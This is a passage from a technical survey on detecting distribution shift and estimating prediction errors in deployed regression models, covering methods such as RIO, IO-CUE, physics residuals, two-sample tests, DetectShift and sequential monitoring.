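- When they stretched the distributions of individual variables within the observed range, the plain Mahalanobis distance ranked first. The researchers had used a Mahalanobis distance to decide which of these points counted as anomalies, which favoured it.
- When they broke the usual relationships between variables, the six versions of outPro took the first six places.
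- When they moved points beyond the observed range, outPro again took the first six places.

On five gene-expression datasets with 475 to 881 variables and at most 240 patients each, outPro generally outperformed the other detectors. The plain Mahalanobis distance was unavailable because there were too few patients to estimate the covariance of so many variables.

These results support the idea that ignoring irrelevant variables counters dilution, but the tests favoured outPro because the researchers altered only the most predictive tenth of the variables, which are the ones outPro focuses on. They did not test whether outPro avoids flagging inputs when only irrelevant variables shift, or whether the inputs it flags have large prediction errors. Poorly trained networks may also have hurt the hidden-feature detectors, since some of the 61 datasets had as few as 47 rows.

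Lu and Ishwaran call an input *functionally OOD* when p(y|x) differs from its training form in regions of the input space that the model relies on. They treat shifts that affect only irrelevant variables as effectively in-distribution. However, outPro cannot observe a change in p(y|x), because it scores new inputs without their true outputs.

outPro can detect inputs with unusual values of the variables that mattered in training. The model may have little basis for its predictions on these inputs, but p(y|x) need not have changed. In the simulation, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves an input by about 0.014, so an anomaly of this size lies barely outside the training range, where the true function is almost the same as at the edge.

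A variable can also become important only after the shift. If every training drive was in clear weather, a variable that records fog has the same value throughout the training data, so the forest cannot learn that it matters. OutPro would then leave that variable out of S, and fog on a later drive would not raise the score through it, however much the fog affected the predictions.

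## Estimating the error from the input and the prediction

Engineers can train a second model to estimate the error from the input x and the prediction ŷ, because they know the true outputs for their training data and can compute the errors there. These estimators are designed to detect failures and don't need a density model of the inputs. They work well on data like the training data, but few experiments have tested them under distribution shift. When the true output obeys a known physical equation, engineers can also check whether the prediction satisfies it, although some predictions with large errors pass this check.

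### A Gaussian process on the errors

RIO, the method that Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation*, proposed, can be added to any trained regression network. It computes the error e = y − ŷ for every training pair and fits a *Gaussian process* to these errors. A Gaussian process estimates the value at a new point from the values at similar training points, and its variance grows when there are few similar points. A function called the kernel defines similarity. RIO's kernel compares both inputs and predictions:

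k = σ_in² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2l_in²)) + σ_out² exp(−|ŷ − ŷ′|²/(2l_out²)).

The lengths l_in and l_out set how quickly similarity fades with distance, and σ_in² and σ_out² set the weight of each part. RIO chooses these four constants and a noise variance σ² to maximise the likelihood of the training errors. For a new input, the estimated error and its variance are

ē = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹e and v = σ_in² + σ_out² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

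Here K holds the similarities between training pairs, the vector k holds the similarities between the new pair and the training pairs, and the vector e holds the training errors. RIO returns the corrected prediction ŷ + ē with variance v.

Suppose there is a single training pair with an error of 0.4 m, both weights are 1, and there is no noise. If the new input and prediction both match the training pair, the estimated error is 0.4 m and the variance is 0. If only the prediction matches, the estimated error is 0.2 m and the variance is 1.5. If neither matches, the estimated error is 0 m and the variance is 2.

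The prediction still contains no information beyond x, but the second part of the kernel adds a different measure of similarity. For example, two photographs of a car 20 m away can differ in most of their pixels but have nearly the same prediction.

Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on 12 tabular datasets and compared it with versions that used only one part of the kernel. The table lists the root-mean-square error of the corrected predictions on four of these datasets.

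| Quantity predicted | Network alone | Input kernel | Prediction kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 2.30 | 2.03 | 1.88 | 1.46 |
| Heating load of buildings | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| Aerofoil noise | 4.82 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 3.07 |

RIO improved on the network alone in all 12 datasets, and the combined kernel generally beat either part alone. On a dataset with over 380 input variables, where dilution makes distances between inputs less informative, the error was 0.88 with the combined kernel and 1.17 with the input kernel alone. For a network that estimates age from photographs, RIO reduced the average error from 7.43 to 6.35 years, and its 95% intervals contained 94% of the true ages.

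This is good evidence that the prediction helps estimate errors on familiar data. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the combined kernel has a lower expected error than either of its two kernels alone, but the proof assumes that the target function is a sum of two functions drawn from Gaussian processes with exactly these two kernels.

Eleven of the 12 datasets were split at random, so these tests provide little evidence about how RIO performs under shift. It may badly underestimate the error there, because v cannot exceed σ_in² + σ_out², however unfamiliar the new pair is. RIO sets these constants from the training errors, so this limit is usually similar in size to those errors. If the constants matched the braking network's ordinary errors of about 0.06 m, RIO's estimate for a completely unfamiliar image would be around 0.1 m, even in the heavy rain that raised the real error above 15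 m. The variance could still rank images by familiarity.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that RIO could resist adversarial attacks, because a confident result requires both a familiar input and a familiar prediction. This is plausible for the earlier attack that pushed predicted distances towards 100 m, since the training distances ended at 50 m. But an attack that changed a prediction from 10 m to 40 m would leave the input and the prediction each familiar on its own. RIO's kernel adds the two similarities, so the variance might rise only a little. A kernel that multiplied them would respond more strongly to the unusual combination.

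RIO also fails if the network fits its training data perfectly, because the training errors are then all zero and the Gaussian process has nothing to learn. Fitting the Gaussian process to held-out data would avoid this.

### A separate network for the variance

A neural network can replace the Gaussian process, which makes it easier to handle images. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, call their version IO-CUE. They freeze the regression model and train a second network g(x, ŷ) on a set of pairs with known true outputs, which they call the probe dataset. For each pair, training minimises

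(y − ŷ)²/(2g) + ½ log g.

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is larger than necessary. For a group of similar pairs, the best value of g is their mean squared error. If two such pairs have errors of 1 m and 3 m, g should be (1 + 9)/2 = 5 m².

The main test of IO-CUE used a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. The probe dataset held about 3,000 images, a tenth of the training data. The test compared IO-CUE with BayesCap, an earlier method that reads only the prediction, and with an ensemble of five networks. The last column of the table shows how well each method distinguished mirror images of the rooms from ordinary ones.

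| Method | Rank correlation with the error, ordinary images | AUROC, mirrored images |
|---|---|---|
| BayesCap | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| IO-CUE | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble | 0.40 | 0.97 |

IO-CUE estimated errors best on ordinary images, but the ensemble was far better at detecting the shift. The depth tests did not include a version of IO-CUE that uses only the image, so they do not show how much the prediction contributed.

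Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the prediction matters. Bramlage and Curio gave g an ordinary image together with the prediction for an altered copy of it, such as a blurred one. They repeated this for four regression models, each trained with a different alteration. For each alteration, the AUROC was lowest for the model trained on it. Because g received the same image in each case, the difference must have come from the predictions. However, g ranked these cases better than it estimated the size of their errors.

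Their explanation is that predictions for familiar inputs form a limited set, and that a prediction outside this set indicates a problem. A map of distances has thousands of values, so it can look wrong in many ways, for example by showing a wall with ragged edges. A single distance can look wrong in far fewer ways. When the braking network places a double-sized car at 10 m instead of 20 m, the prediction is wrong but still an ordinary distance. The method is therefore likely to gain more from the prediction when the output is a field than when it is a single number.

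IO-CUE improved when the probe dataset contained more kinds of failure. Adding blurred and recoloured images improved detection of both mirrored rooms and street scenes. In a separate test, adding mirrored images raised the AUROC on street scenes from about 0.6 to 0.99. Such images are easy to add because the effect of each alteration on the true output is known. Mirroring a photograph mirrors its distance map, and blurring leaves the map unchanged. Engineers cannot create probe examples this way for a shift whose effect on the true output they don't know.

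### The probability of a large error

Sometimes the user needs to know only whether the error exceeds some limit ε. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, show that the best detector for this purpose ranks inputs by

P_B(x) = P(|y − ŷ| > ε | x).

A simple version estimates p(y|x) with a second model and adds up the probability of all outputs more than ε from ŷ. If the network returns 28.5 m and ε is 3 m, P_B is the probability that the true distance is below 25.5 m or above 31.5 m.

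P_B uses the same kind of model as the output term of the joint likelihood, log p(ŷ|x), but is more useful because it estimates the probability that the error exceeds ε. On the fast sine wave, the likelihood ranked a constant prediction of 0.9 above the more accurate constant prediction of 0. With ε = 0.8, P_B ranks them correctly, at 53% for the prediction of 0.9 and 41% for the prediction of 0. The ranking depends on ε and reverses at ε = 0.5.

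Estimates of p(y|x) are often inaccurate, so Altieri and colleagues tried to compensate with a *diversity* score. They draw two plausible outputs y₁ and y₂ from the estimated distribution, compute how far each is from ŷ, and call these distances d₁ and d₂. The score is

H(x) = E[h(d₁, d₂)],

averaged over many draws, where h is a function still to be chosen. If h is 1 when both distances exceed ε and 0 otherwise, H equals P_B² and ranks inputs exactly as P_B does. If h is (d₁ − d₂)², H is twice the variance of the distance, which misses a consistent error. For example, if every plausible output is close to 40 m and the prediction is 28.5 m, both distances are about 11.5 m and the score is near zero.

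Altieri and colleagues therefore trained a small network to compute h. Training lowers the score on training pairs whose error is at most ε and raises it on the others. They tested the method on eight tabular datasets, with ten random splits of each, and compared it with detectors that use the estimated probability directly.

The learned score raised the AUROC by at most 0.034 for absolute errors and 0.037 for errors relative to the size of the prediction. On a ship-engine dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.939 to 0.973 at one limit, and the false-alarm rate needed to catch 90% of large errors fell from 19% to 9%. On a power-plant dataset, the AUROC rose only from 0.714 to 0.722, and catching 90% of large errors still meant flagging 67% of the good predictions. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between random splits. RIO, one of the methods used to estimate the error distribution,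 never produced the best baseline.

Detectors based on p(y|x) usually did better than those that learned the distribution of the error directly. Altieri and colleagues suggest that using the regression model during training may be responsible. They fitted the detectors on the regression model's training data, and a network's errors on its own training data tend to be too small.

### When several networks agree and are wrong

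If the regression model produces several predictions for the same input, their spread can also serve as the uncertainty score. The predictions can come from a *deep ensemble*, which is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, or from a single network with Monte Carlo dropout. Some papers use the entropy of the predictions instead of their spread. The two scores rank inputs in the same order if the predictions are normally distributed, because entropy then depends only on the standard deviation.

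The spread measures only part of the error. For an ensemble,

average squared error of the members = (error of their mean)² + (spread)².

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the double-sized car as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m. The spread is 0.14 m, but the true distance is 20 m, so their mean is off by 10 m. As with a separately trained density model, different starting points do not remove an error that every network learns from the same images.

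Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Variational Inference*, demonstrated a similar problem on a curve. They generated 120 training points from y = cos(4(x + 0.2)) plus noise, with x between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Dropout did not show the added uncertainty away from the data, and the ensemble showed it poorly, especially in the gap. The true curve reaches 1 at x = −0.2, in the gap, but a network that joined the two patches with a straight line would predict about −0.03 there. If every member of the ensemble did this, their predictions would be almost identical and wrong by about 1.

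Networks can also have very different weights and still make similar predictions. Pequignot and colleagues compared a method that rewards varied weights with one that rewards varied predictions. On data on concrete strength, the first method's weights had higher entropy (1,088 against 332), but its predictions had much lower entropy (−435 against 273). Only the second method clearly separated test data from artificial inputs, which the researchers made by drawing each variable at random from its training range. The test favoured the second method, because its training had rewarded varied predictions on inputs drawn in the same way. For classifiers, *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) likewise found that the members of ordinary ensembles can be too similar for a disagreement score to work well.

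Ensembles are nevertheless strong baselines, as the result on mirrored rooms shows. Dropout is less dependable and did much worse than the joint likelihood on the wave equation. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) used both methods to form error intervals for predicted airflow. They multiplied the spread of the predictions by a constant q, chosen so that the intervals contained 90% of the true values. This constant was 2.35 for an ensemble of five but about 1.6 billion for dropout, because the dropout spread was almost zero. Both sets of intervals had the right coverage, but the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, so they could not be used to tell which predictions were worse.

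### Error estimators under shift

RIO, IO-CUE and the detectors in *Beyond the Norms* are regression models too, fitted to errors or outputs from data like the original model's training data. On unfamiliar inputs they have to extrapolate, as the original model does, and they can be wrong with high confidence for the same reasons. For example, IO-CUE's results on mirrored rooms were weak before it was trained on altered images.

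Error estimators also cannot reveal pure concept shift, for the same reason as any other detector that sees only x and ŷ.

Conformal calibration solves neither problem. It corrects the width of error intervals using held-back pairs, but its guarantee assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution. A sensible precaution is to run an input-only detector alongside the error estimator and to trust a low estimated error less when the detector raises an alarm.

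### Checking the prediction against a physical equation

In many scientific problems, the true output satisfies a known equation. For example, air flowing slowly enough not to be compressed must enter each small region at the same rate as it leaves. A detector can insert the predicted velocities into the equation for this balance, approximating its derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points. The difference between the two sides is the *physics residual*, which can be computed without true outputs or a learned density.

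Jabbary and Ghanavati tested this on networks that predict airflow around aerofoils. For three kinds of network, the rank correlation between the average residual of a prediction and its error was 0.40, 0.61 and 0.85. The residual identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the largest residuals achieved about 67% of the error reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. Combining the residual with the spread of an ensemble raised this to 91%.

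A small residual does not guarantee a small error. For example, the steady temperature T along a rod with no heat source satisfies T″ = 0. If a model predicts T + e, where e is the error, the residual is e″, so it depends on the error's curvature rather than its size.

| Error at position s | Largest error | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smooth bump, 0.5 sin(πs) | 0.5 | 4.9 |
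| Fine ripple, 0.01 sin(50πs) | 0.01 | 247 |

The bump is 50 times larger than the ripple but has a residual 50 times smaller. The detector misses the constant error unless it also checks the temperatures at the ends of the rod. Jabbary and Ghanavati similarly warn that a smooth airflow field close to the undisturbed stream can have almost no residual and still be entirely wrong.

Blurred predictions, which average over the possible outputs, are a particular concern here too. If the equation is linear, like the wave equation, an average of solutions is also a solution, so the residual would be zero however wrong the prediction was.

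A correct field can also have a large residual if the grid is coarse or the equation leaves out part of the physics. In one test by Jabbary and Ghanavati, three rounds of a learned correction reduced the mean squared error of one velocity component from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. Training a network to keep its residual small may also make the residual less informative about the error. The correlation between residual and error was 0.40 with such training and 0.61 without it.

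Recent work uses conformal methods to calibrate the residual. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) computes residuals for a set of calibration inputs and finds a bound that, say, 90% of them satisfy. New predictions whose residuals exceed the bound can go to a slower, conventional solver. The calibration needs no true outputs, since the residual of an exact solution is zero. The method guarantees that about 90% of new predictions will satisfy the bound if their inputs come from the calibration distribution. This controls the false-alarm rate but does not limit the error. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is difficult to convert into physical units. Their main method also leaves out the boundary conditions, which would expose errors like the constant one in the rod. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty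 Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that residuals show local violations of the equation but do not give a statistically meaningful bound on the error.

To obtain intervals in physical units, *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates with true outputs. It divides each calibration error by 1 + λ|R|, where R is the residual and λ is a constant, and takes a high quantile q of the results. The interval for a new prediction is

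ŷ ± q(1 + λ|R|).

With q = 0.2 and λ = 1, the half-width is 0.2 when the residual is 0 and 0.8 when it is 3. An error that leaves no residual therefore gets the narrowest interval. The paper also withdrew a theorem that bounded the loss of coverage using only changes in the input distribution. The corrected version adds a condition on how outputs depend on inputs, and concept shift changes this dependence.

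The evidence on how the residual behaves under shift is mixed. For the weakest of Jabbary and Ghanavati's three networks, the correlation between the residual and the error was 0.40 on ordinary test data. When training covered only a limited range of conditions, the correlation was 0.31 for unseen angles of the aerofoil and 0.75 for unseen Reynolds numbers, which combine the speed, size and viscosity of the flow. They also used a network trained only on aerofoils to predict the flow around a cylinder. Away from the surface, the residual, adjusted for flow speed, was about seven times larger than for well-predicted aerofoils. They had no true flow for the cylinder, so they could not measure how closely the residual followed the error.

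## Testing batches of predictions and using true outputs that arrive later

Engineers can detect much smaller shifts by testing several hundred cases together than by judging each case separately, because random variation averages out. If they also obtain some of the true outputs, they can detect concept shift, which no detector that uses only x and ŷ can find.

### How power grows with the batch

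Suppose the mean of x₁ rises by only 0.3, instead of 3, in the earlier example with 100 independent coordinates and f(x) = x₁. If the training set is large enough that its averages are effectively exact, a two-sided test on a single prediction detects 6% of shifted cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The average of n predictions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so for a batch of 100, the shift is three standard deviations and the test detects it 85% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

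A generic input test could average the inputs in the batch and use the squared length of that average. The table compares the two tests.

| Batch size | Power of the average prediction | Power of the average input's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 16% | 6% |
| 100 | 85% | 16% |
| 500 | 100% | 86% |

The input test needs about five times as many cases because it does not use the fact that only x₁ matters. If an unused coordinate shifts instead, testing the predictions cannot detect the shift, however large the batch.

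### Two-sample tests and dimension

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Here one set is a reference sample of ordinary cases and the other is the new batch. The test can compare inputs, predictions or input-prediction pairs.

For a single number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 20% of the reference distances and 80% of the traffic-jam distances are below 10 m, the gap is at least 0.6. Testing inputs with K numbers takes K tests, one for each number. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by raising an alarm only if at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05/K.

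The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a kernel k, which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)].

Here x and x′ are reference inputs, and z and z′ are new ones. The result is zero if the distributions match, and positive if inputs resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. To obtain a p-value, a permutation test repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and counts how often the MMD between the random sets is at least as large as the original MMD.

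A third approach trains a *domain classifier* to distinguish reference cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the distributions differ.

Dilution affects the first two approaches too. In the 100-coordinate example, the squared distance between two training inputs averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. Raising the mean of x₁ by 3 increases the average squared distance between an old input and a new one only to 209. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, showed that the power of such tests falls polynomially as the dimension grows when the comparison is "fair", meaning that adding dimensions does not make the distributions more different. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) describes this condition as a constant Kullback–Leibler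 (KL) divergence.

A trained classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant columns. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) shifted one variable and added columns of noise. Classifier-based tests had about the same power with 400 columns as a test that binned the data had with four.

### Testing predictions in place of inputs

The best-known comparison of these options, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), concerns image classifiers. It applied ten kinds of simulated shift to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of one class. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The table shows the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5% significance level.

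| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, one test each | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Not run |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not run |
| Class probabilities, one test each | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted class only | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
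| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Testing the class probabilities worked best overall, and one likely reason is the Bonferroni correction, which makes the p-value threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. For a colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, the threshold for each value is about 0.00002, whereas for ten class probabilities it is 0.005 each.

Batch size mattered as much as the choice of test. Removing images of one class, a form of target shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The test on class probabilities found it in 7% of trials with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000.

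The input-based results appear reliable. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated three of the tests on images and obtained detection rates that differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. It did not repeat the tests on predictions.

The advantage of testing predictions rather than inputs may be smaller in regression. The best test used ten probabilities per image, but an ordinary regression model returns one number. The test that reduced each image to its predicted class did worse than the separate pixel tests with 100 or more images. A predicted distance contains more detail than a class label, but it doesn't show how confident the network is. A model that predicts a whole field has the opposite problem, because its output can have as many dimensions as its input.

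Large batches also make harmless shifts detectable. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

### Images, outputs or both

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared input-based and output-based drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. Their classifier predicted 14 findings. One detector applied MMD to 512 autoencoder features of each image, another to the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third to the features and outputs combined.

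The combined detector was usually more sensitive than the image detector, but the output detector was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a prediction adds no information to the complete input, because the autoencoder had discarded part of each image and the classifier's outputs may have restored some of that information.

Sensitivity depended heavily on which patients became more common. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those aged 65 and over only when it reached 30%. When the researchers added male patients, the p-value fell below 0.05 at a 40% increase. With 500 images per sample, it never fell below 0.1, and a small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

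The combined detector also responded to the first wave of COVID-19, after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC for its 14 findings barely changed. Kore and colleagues interpret this as performance monitoring failing to detect the shift. Someone who cares only about accuracy on those 14 findings could instead count the detector's response as a false alarm.

Other medical researchers have adopted output testing. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* applies MMD to a classifier's outputs on hospital records in a rolling 14-day window, roughly the length of the average patient's stay. These studies all use classifiers, and no one seems to have published an equivalent comparison of testing inputs, predictions or both for a regression model.

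### What true outputs make possible

In the earlier example where a correlation of 0.95 changed to −0.95, x and y had opposite signs in about 10% of pairs before the change and 90% after it. Suppose engineers learn the true outputs for five new cases and raise an alarm if x and y have opposite signs in at least four of them. This rule would raise a false alarm about 0.05% of the time when nothing had changed, and would detect the change 92% of the time.

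Most concept shifts are less dramatic, so engineers need a general test. One option is a two-sample test on pairs (x, y). Pullu and colleagues tried this on 20 artificial data streams from five families, with class labels instead of continuous outputs. All the streams were designed so that p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. MMD and tests based on random projections detected the change in every family. Tests of one column at a time missed it in four families, and the fifth had a flaw that also changed the distribution of the labels. Applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each column of the pairs, including y, still missed the change in two families. A test needs access to both x and y, and it has to examine how they vary together.

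A test on pairs does not show which part of the distribution changed. An alarm could come from a harmless change in p(x).

### Separating the shifts with DetectShift

Maia Polo and colleagues designed DetectShift to separate them, for regression as well as classification. It compares a set of old pairs with a set of new pairs, all with known true outputs, and tests whether p(y|x) has changed as follows:

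1. Mix the old and new pairs, record the origin of each, and split the mixture into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit one classifier that predicts a pair's origin from x and y, and another that uses x alone.
3. Convert each classifier's output into a density ratio. With equal numbers of old and new pairs, this is the probability of "new" divided by the probability of "old".
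4. Average the logarithm of each ratio over the new pairs in the test part. The results estimate two KL divergences, KL(x, y) for the whole pair and KL(x) for the input.
5. Subtract to obtain KL(y|x) = KL(x, y) − KL(x), which measures the change in p(y|x).

One of their simulations shows how the subtraction works. The input x is standard normal, and y given x is normal with mean x and variance 1. Raising the mean of x, or the mean of y given x, by d adds d²/2 to the corresponding divergence. The table gives the exact values for d = 0.4.

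| Change | KL(x, y) | KL(x) | KL(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of x rises by 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| y rises by 0.4 at every x | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The estimates are noisy, so DetectShift computes a p-value for each. For p(x, y), p(x) and p(y), it uses permutation tests, which control the false-alarm rate even if the classifiers are poor. For p(y|x), it fits a model Q of the distribution of y given x. It then replaces the true outputs of the new test pairs with random draws from Q and recomputes the statistic, repeating this B times. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of recomputed values at least as large as the original statistic.

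Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate of this last test is at most the chosen level plus the average total variation distance between Q and the true distribution, taken over all the new test outputs together. A small error in Q therefore matters more in a larger batch. If Q is normal with the right variance but its mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation everywhere, this distance is 0.04 for one case and 0.38 for 100. At a chosen level of 5%, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate for 100 cases is then 43%.

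In simulations with 500 pairs per set, DetectShift had more power than the alternatives against changes in p(y|x), and about the same power against changes in p(x) or p(y). However, every method used the correct Q in the comparison for p(y|x), so the result doesn't show how well the test works when engineers have to estimate Q from data. Another limitation is that, in regression, the test for p(x|y) requires engineers to sort the continuous outputs into bins.

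Other methods also test whether p(y|x) differs between two samples. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) averages conformal p-values over the new labelled sample, and its theory allows p(x) to differ between the samples. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) compares the whole distribution of y at given inputs, which includes comparing two regression curves as a special case.

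### How many labelled cases a rise in error requires

Often the practical question is simply whether the average error has risen. The braking network's average error was 0.06 m. If its errors are normal and centred on zero, the absolute error has a standard deviation of about 0.045 m. Suppose a shift multiplies every error by 1 + r. A one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% then needs roughly

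n = [0.045 × (1.645 + 0.842(1 + r)) / (0.06r)]²

independent cases with true outputs.

| Rise in average error | New average error | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.066 m | About 380 |
| 20% | 0.072 m | About 100 |
| 50% | 0.090 m | About 20 |

Detecting a rise in average error that is half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Rare failures are harder to detect than the formula implies. If 1% of the predictions go wrong by 5 m and the rest stay the same, the average error rises by about 80%. Detecting a uniform rise of that size would take about ten cases, but a batch needs about 160 to have an 80% chance of containing even one of the failures.

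### Monitoring without too many false alarms

The formula applies to a single test. An engineer who tests a new, independent batch every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Rechecking a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) showed that recomputing an ordinary test with a nominal level of 10% after each new case quickly pushes its false-alarm rate above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the planned tests fixes this but reduces power.

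They propose a *sequential* test instead. It computes an upper limit U on the model's average loss under ordinary conditions and a lower limit L on its average loss since deployment. L is valid at all times simultaneously, so engineers can check it as often as they like. The test raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance that the engineers choose, so it ignores shifts that do little or no harm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the data keep changing.

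The loss has to be bounded, which is automatic for classification mistakes but not for regression errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a bound reasonable for rainfall, but possibly not for financial losses. A loose bound also widens the margin between U and the measured average. If distance errors can reach 50 m, the simplest version of U, computed from 1,000 ordinary cases at 95% confidence, is 1.9 m above the measured average, which is too wide a margin to be useful for a network with an average error of 0.06 m. Counting every error above 1 m as exactly 1 m reduces the margin to 0.04 m. Limits that adapt to the variance of the losses are tighter still. Podkopaev and Ramdas used only classifiers in their experiments.

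*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested sequential monitoring on regression. When a true output arrives, the method computes the absolute error |y − ŷ| and converts it to a conformal p-value by comparing it with earlier errors. It then bets that the p-values will be small, large or neither. A bet on small values multiplies the current stake by 1.5 − p, which is 1.49 for p = 0.01 and 0.6 for p = 0.9. The stake is a martingale like the one in the braking system, but each p-value comes from a different labelled case. If the order of the cases carries no information, the p-values are independent and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold. Twelve consecutive p-values of 0.01 would reach that level if the whole stake were on small values.

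A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. When it signals a change, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and uses these estimates to reweight the earlier errors, so that a mild covariate shift does not trigger the main alarm. If the main alarm is triggered while the input martingale stays low, WATCH diagnoses concept shift. If the input martingale has also risen, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. The diagnosis of concept shift can be wrong if the inputs have shifted in a way that their nearest-neighbour score does not detect, and the diagnosis of extreme covariate shift can be wrong if the estimated weights are inaccurate.

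Prinster and colleagues measured how many cases passed between a concept shift and the alarm in three regression datasets. They compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which monitored how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true output. In the first two columns of results, the methods had to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. In the last two, they only had to average at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

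| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Interval misses, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Interval misses, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the strict guarantee, but much of this advantage disappeared under the weaker one. Part of the difference probably arises because checking only whether an interval contains the true output discards the size of the error. The methods also have different targets, since a conformal martingale can respond to any change in the distribution of the errors, including an improvement. In a test with a benign covariate shift on the medical data, the intervals contained the true output more often after the shift, yet the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm, while the reweighted one did not.

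### When only a few true outputs arrive

True outputs are often expensive, while inputs and predictions are plentiful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines them. A second model supplies an estimated loss for every case, and the few true outputs correct its bias:

average loss ≈ average estimated loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − estimated loss) on labelled cases.

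For the distance network, an error estimator such as IO-CUE could supply the estimates. If it estimates an average error of 0.10 m on 1,500 unlabelled images, and the true errors on 100 labelled images are on average 0.03 m larger than its estimates, the corrected average error is 0.13 m. The corrected average is unbiased even when the estimator is poor, but a poor estimator does little to reduce the uncertainty in that average.

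The published gains are modest and come mainly from classification. In one image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the true loss crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents another method for detecting a rise in error without true outputs. Such methods depend on assumptions that a concept shift can violate without being detected.

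Kore and colleagues warn that if a hospital selects cases to label in proportion to its former patient population, the measured performance can stay constant while the real performance falls. A test on the inputs can show that the selection is out of date.

### Forecasts, where the truth arrives one step later

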